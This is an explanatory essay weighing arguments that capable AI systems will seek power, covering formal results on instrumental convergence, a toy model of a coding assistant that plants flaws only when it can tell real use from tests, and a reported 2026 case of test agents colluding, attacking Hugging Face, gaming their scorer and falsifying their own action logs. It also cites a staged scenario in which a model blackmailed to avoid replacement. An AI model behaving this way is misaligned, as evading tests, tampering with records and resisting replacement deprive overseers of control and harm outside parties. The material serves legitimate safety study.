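Bostrom's name for the idea in the second and third steps is *instrumental convergence*, because agents with different goals converge on the same means.

The argument assumes an idealised agent that considers every action open to it, including ones its designers never thought of, and acts on any advantage, however small. A real system could fall short in either way. An agent that ignored gains of less than 5 per cent would still disable the switch, because doing so gains it 10 per cent, but one that never considered the switch would leave it alone, however much it stood to gain.

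### Systems that only partly pursue goals

The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned the whole approach in a 2018 post, *Realism about rationality*. He described a mindset in which intelligence has a simple and powerful theory, as motion does. He explained his doubts by comparing momentum, which physicists can define exactly, with evolutionary fitness, which biologists find useful even though no simple formula gives the fitness of a particular animal. If intelligence is more like fitness, theorems about ideal agents may reveal little about the complicated systems that people build.

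This is a good reason to distrust exact predictions, but a weaker reason to distrust broad ones. Biologists don't need a formula for fitness to predict that animals will tend to run from predators. Someone who shares Ngo's doubts could still accept that capable systems will tend to avoid interruption, provided the evidence for this doesn't come only from the theorems.

Katja Grace made a more specific objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where "x-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. She pointed out that "goal-directed" can describe either a system that tends to bring about some result in a range of situations or one that maximises expected utility. Companies have an economic reason to build the first kind, because customers can give it an objective and leave it to work. But the argument for danger depends on something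 close to the second kind, which takes every effective opportunity to pursue its goal.

No physical system can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculation is far too large. Grace uses the term *pseudo-agents* for systems that push towards a goal without maximising anything. A thermostat is a very simple example, while a much more extreme one would keep a room at 68°F by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire. She also imagines a household robot that falls between the two and follows a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably, but none of its rules would lead it to look for new ways of tidying or to redesign itself.

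Some people expect such systems to turn into maximisers, because an agent with inconsistent preferences does badly by its own standards and so has a reason to correct them. Grace replies that the corrections may not work. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, and also has confused preferences about oranges. If it resolves the confusion by valuing oranges the same as pears, its preferences are still circular. She suspects that such failures are rarer than improvements, but says that nobody knows how fast real systems would become consistent or how consistent they would have to be to cause a disaster.

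She also doubts that customers will want the most extreme agents. If maximisers are hard to control, a buyer will prefer a system that does most of the job without harmful side effects, just as many employers prefer staff who follow rules. But she concedes that buyers will probably choose more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm will fall on other people.

Grace's objection shows that describing both useful and dangerous systems as "goal-directed" isn't enough to establish that useful systems will be dangerous, but it doesn't show that pseudo-agents are safe. She says that humans may not be very far along the scale from thermostats to maximisers, yet are similar enough to maximisers to be alarming.

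### What the formal results prove

Several researchers have tried to prove the second and third steps of Bostrom's argument. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues studied an agent that moves between a finite number of states, knows where every action leads and collects a reward that depends on its state. They assumed that the agent acts optimally and that the environment has certain symmetries, for instance that being switched off leads to one state while staying on leads to many. They proved that for most ways of assigning rewards, the best policy keeps more options open, which in such an environment usually means staying on.

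The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that formal studies of this kind often leave out the agent's possible preferences about its own actions. An agent that loves calculating π, for example, might not want to stop in order to conquer anything. His own analysis allows for such preferences. He assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and whose desires are, in effect, drawn at random. Before the draw, no outcome is likely to satisfy the agent better than any other, and a strong like is as probable as an equally strong dislike. How much the agent likes one outcome is also independent of how much it likes another.

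Gallow proves that, for any two actions, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either one. So if we know only that an agent's desires are random, we have no reason to expect it to prefer seizing a power station to leaving it alone.

Biases appear when there are more options. Suppose the agent can take one prize today or wait and choose from four others tomorrow, and the game ends when it takes a prize. If its desires for the five prizes come from the same distribution, today's prize is its favourite 20 per cent of the time, so it waits the other 80 per cent. An agent with random desires therefore tends to make choices that leave it more options later.

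A similar calculation favours an agent keeping its present desires. Suppose it can choose between two outcomes if it keeps them, but will certainly get a third if it changes them. On the same assumption about the distribution, the third outcome is the best by its present desires only one time in three, so it keeps them two times in three. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. Agents could still usually preserve them without being required to.

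The third bias Gallow describes, which he proves for desires that follow a bell curve, is towards actions whose results are more predictable. This can work against seeking power, because plans for gaining power may offer more choices later but also leave more to chance. Gallow has written that he has no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular case.

None of these biases is a drive for survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Because roulette can lead to more choices, an agent with random desires may well be more likely to play. He also warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely". Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will almost certainly pick neither.

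Finally, Gallow distinguishes what would help an agent from what it makes sense for the agent to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't trying to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. He concludes that the biases he found at best weakly support the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

Gallow's result depends on an idealisation too. He draws an agent's desires for different outcomes independently and at random, so an agent that strongly wants a world with 100 paperclips is no more likely to want one with 101. Most goals that people would give a machine aren't like this. An agent meant to make money, prove theorems or win a war can generally do it better with more resources. Random desires therefore remove much of the reason for wanting resources before the calculation begins. Gallow adopted them to test Bostrom's claim on its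 own terms, and they serve that purpose, but they are less suitable for predicting what a company's trained system will do.

In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney reached a more favourable conclusion. He defined power and convergence in a general decision-theoretic framework and found some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he thought the claim might not predict much, because people often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. Whether a library or a fleet of lorries gives an agent more power, for example, depends on whether it wants to prove theorems or deliver milk. Convergence is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, since an agent that controlled everything could achieve almost any goal. The formal case is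 therefore stronger for an extremely powerful future system than for the systems people use now.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who take the risk from AI seriously, accept that the force of the argument is still under investigation. They suggest strengthening the argument with assumptions about the agent's surroundings. If people constantly shut AI systems down, replace them and frustrate their goals, a system that wants to survive has more reason for conflict than one that people treat well. They also need much less from the argument than Bostrom does, since it only has to lower by a few percentage points the probability that AI systems will share human values.

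### Acting as if

A defender of the concern can accept that no real system maximises expected utility and still say that the idealisation is harmless, like ignoring air resistance for the falling brick. An approximate agent may show the same tendencies in a weaker form. Suppose the agent in the prize game follows its desires only half of the time and tosses a coin otherwise. It will wait in 65 per cent of cases instead of 80, so the bias shrinks but remains. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli made this point more generally in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), showing that similar tendencies appear under several decision procedures that are far from optimal, as long as the same procedure can be redirected to many different goals.

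Describing what a system "wants" can help predict its behaviour even if the description isn't literally true. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the *intentional stance*. A person playing chess against a computer can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, without reading its code or settling whether a computer can want anything.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that people who test AI should worry about any system that behaves as if it were reasoning strategically. They mention weeds that have evolved to look like crops because farmers pulled up the ones that didn't. The farmer is deceived, although the weed has no plan. They also describe researchers who tried to breed digital organisms that copied themselves slowly, by checking how fast they copied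 during test periods. The organisms evolved to copy slowly in those periods and quickly the rest of the time.

But describing a system as wanting something is a reliable way to predict its behaviour only within limits. If we say that Grace's household robot wants a tidy house, we correctly predict that it will pick up socks, because its rules produce tidying. We would also wrongly predict that it will stop the family from buying more socks, because the robot doesn't search for new ways to reach a tidy house. The danger in Bostrom's argument therefore comes from a broad enough search for ways to reach a goal, and doesn't require perfect consistency. Pointing out that no system is a perfect maximiser doesn't refute the warning, but anyone who applies the warning to a particular system still has to show that it searches in this way.

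### A model that could test the extinction argument

The formal results cover only parts of the argument. Kovarik and colleagues used the method they had illustrated with the Moon rocket to ask what a model would need to include to test all of it. They consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal will result in human extinction if an AI pursues it to the extreme. They call this a version of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They take no side on whether the hypothesis is true, but examine the following argument for it.

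1. People's attempts to specify their values completely will be imperfect.
2. An imperfect goal gives an agent reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Extreme disruption would kill people, who depend on their surroundings.
4. Restrictions on the agent will fail if it is powerful enough, because there are many ways round them.

Each step requires something of the model. The table gives the requirements along with an example of a model that lacks each one.

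| What the model needs | A model without it |
|---|---|
| The things people value are not basic units of the model | A game with two moves, labelled "help" and "harm" |
| The agent can alter or dismantle almost anything | Conference software with scenery that nobody can change |
| Some outcomes represent human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
| The agent has some way round its restrictions | A model of the Earth built inside the game Minecraft |
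| The modellers chose it as a reasonably accurate picture of what they are studying | Chess, as a model of a medieval war |

A model meets the fourth requirement if it contains other agents that respond flexibly, lets the agent copy itself, puts the restrictions inside the world where the agent can tamper with them, or includes effects that the designer doesn't know about.

To prove anything, researchers also need a model simple enough for experts to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly optimal. They can do this for small puzzles and some forms of poker, but each requirement in the table makes it harder. A model with only 100 objects, each of which the agent can either leave intact or dismantle, has about 10³⁰ possible states. If the model also contains people who respond flexibly, researchers have to work out how those people would respond to every plan.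 Kovarik and colleagues describe models that meet all but one of the first four requirements, and even those are too complicated to analyse this way. The real world meets every requirement in the table, but nobody can find nearly optimal strategies for it and prove that they are nearly optimal.

A model too complicated for proofs can still be useful for experiments. But experiments that bear on the extreme case may require building increasingly powerful AI, which would increase the danger if there is one. Kovarik and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that the risk of extinction, whether real or not, is "invisible to current scientific methods".

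This conclusion depends on their judgement that a simple model can't meet the requirements, which they find plausible but don't prove. To get around this, they suggest splitting the question into parts and studying each with a manageable model. Gallow's work does something like this for the second step. But even if every part were sound, someone would still have to show that the parts fit together, and that an AI could become powerful enough for the extreme case to matter.

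If they are right, the lack of a convincing formal model of extinction is not evidence of either safety or danger, because researchers would probably lack one either way. The extinction argument would remain mostly a claim that extinction is possible, and people would have to judge it by how well each step fits what they know about real systems.

### Reassurance from a toy model

Toy models can also make AI look safer than it is. The 2025 paper on AI testing considers a company that runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it only if it writes no insecure code in any of them. People will then use it 10,000 times. The table shows what happens under three assumptions about how the assistant behaves if it has a hidden aim of planting security flaws. The 1 per cent in the last row is invented.

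| Assumption | Chance of passing every test | Average number of flaws after release |
|---|---|---|
| It plants flaws at random, 1 per cent of the time | 1 in 23,000 | 100 |
| It chooses the best rate for its aim, but can't tell tests from real use | 37 per cent | 10 |
| It recognises 1 per cent of real uses for certain and plants flaws only then | 100 per cent | 100 |

Under the second assumption, the assistant does best by planting a flaw in about one in 1,001 tasks, because a higher rate would make it too likely to fail a test. If the company ran 10,000 tests instead of 1,000, the best rate for the assistant would fall, and the average number of flaws after release would drop from ten to one. A manager might conclude that enough testing can make the harm as small as she likes.

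Kovařík and colleagues use this case to warn against mistaking a result about a model for a result about reality. Under the third assumption, more tests make no difference because the assistant never misbehaves in a test. More tests also wouldn't help if the assistant could do harm in ways that the testers don't notice. The same warning applies to someone who proves that an ideal agent would seek power and then claims that the next AI product will.

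The second assumption is also becoming harder to defend. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. Testers could therefore miss dangerous abilities before a system's release.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the agents' messages and records of their reasoning. METR, an organisation that studies the abilities and behaviour of AI systems, describes the investigators' findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

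OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the scoring worked, and they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some also falsified parts of the record of their own actions, in about 7 per cent of the records that investigators examined.

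These agents were not perfect maximisers, but they sought access to other computers, information and help as means to a narrow goal. They also got round restrictions with the help of other agents and by tampering with the system that recorded their actions. This is direct evidence against the view that only an ideal agent would do such things. Before such cases, a sceptic could say that this behaviour existed only in thought experiments. The way the agents got round their restrictions also supports part of the fourth step in the argument that Kovarik and colleagues examined.

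Other details fit the idealisation badly. Many agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and some crashed their own runs doing so. An agent that maximised its own score would have little reason to do this. It could have been maximising the group's success instead, but a theory that can explain any behaviour by choosing a suitable goal afterwards doesn't predict much. The agents also duplicated work, quarrelled over shared equipment and put great effort into getting past a check on their records that OpenAI hadn't switched on.

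The incident provides little evidence about the more extreme steps. The agents were trying to pass a test, and their readiness to sacrifice their own runs fits poorly with a general drive to survive. There is some evidence elsewhere of resistance to replacement. Kovařík and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 84 per cent of the time in a staged scenario in which another model was due to replace it. But neither case shows that an AI would seek unlimited resources or could overcome organised human opposition.

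METR's investigation also left open whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and how training had produced it. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on often unreliable AI systems to analyse it. The agents may have been searching broadly for ways to reach a goal, as Bostrom's argument requires, or training may have given them narrower habits, such as hunting for loopholes whenever a program is scoring them. Both explanations fit an attack aimed at a scoring program, but they lead to different predictions about agents that are not being scored. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the training and the tasks and see when the behaviour stops, much as Levins varied the assumptions in his models.
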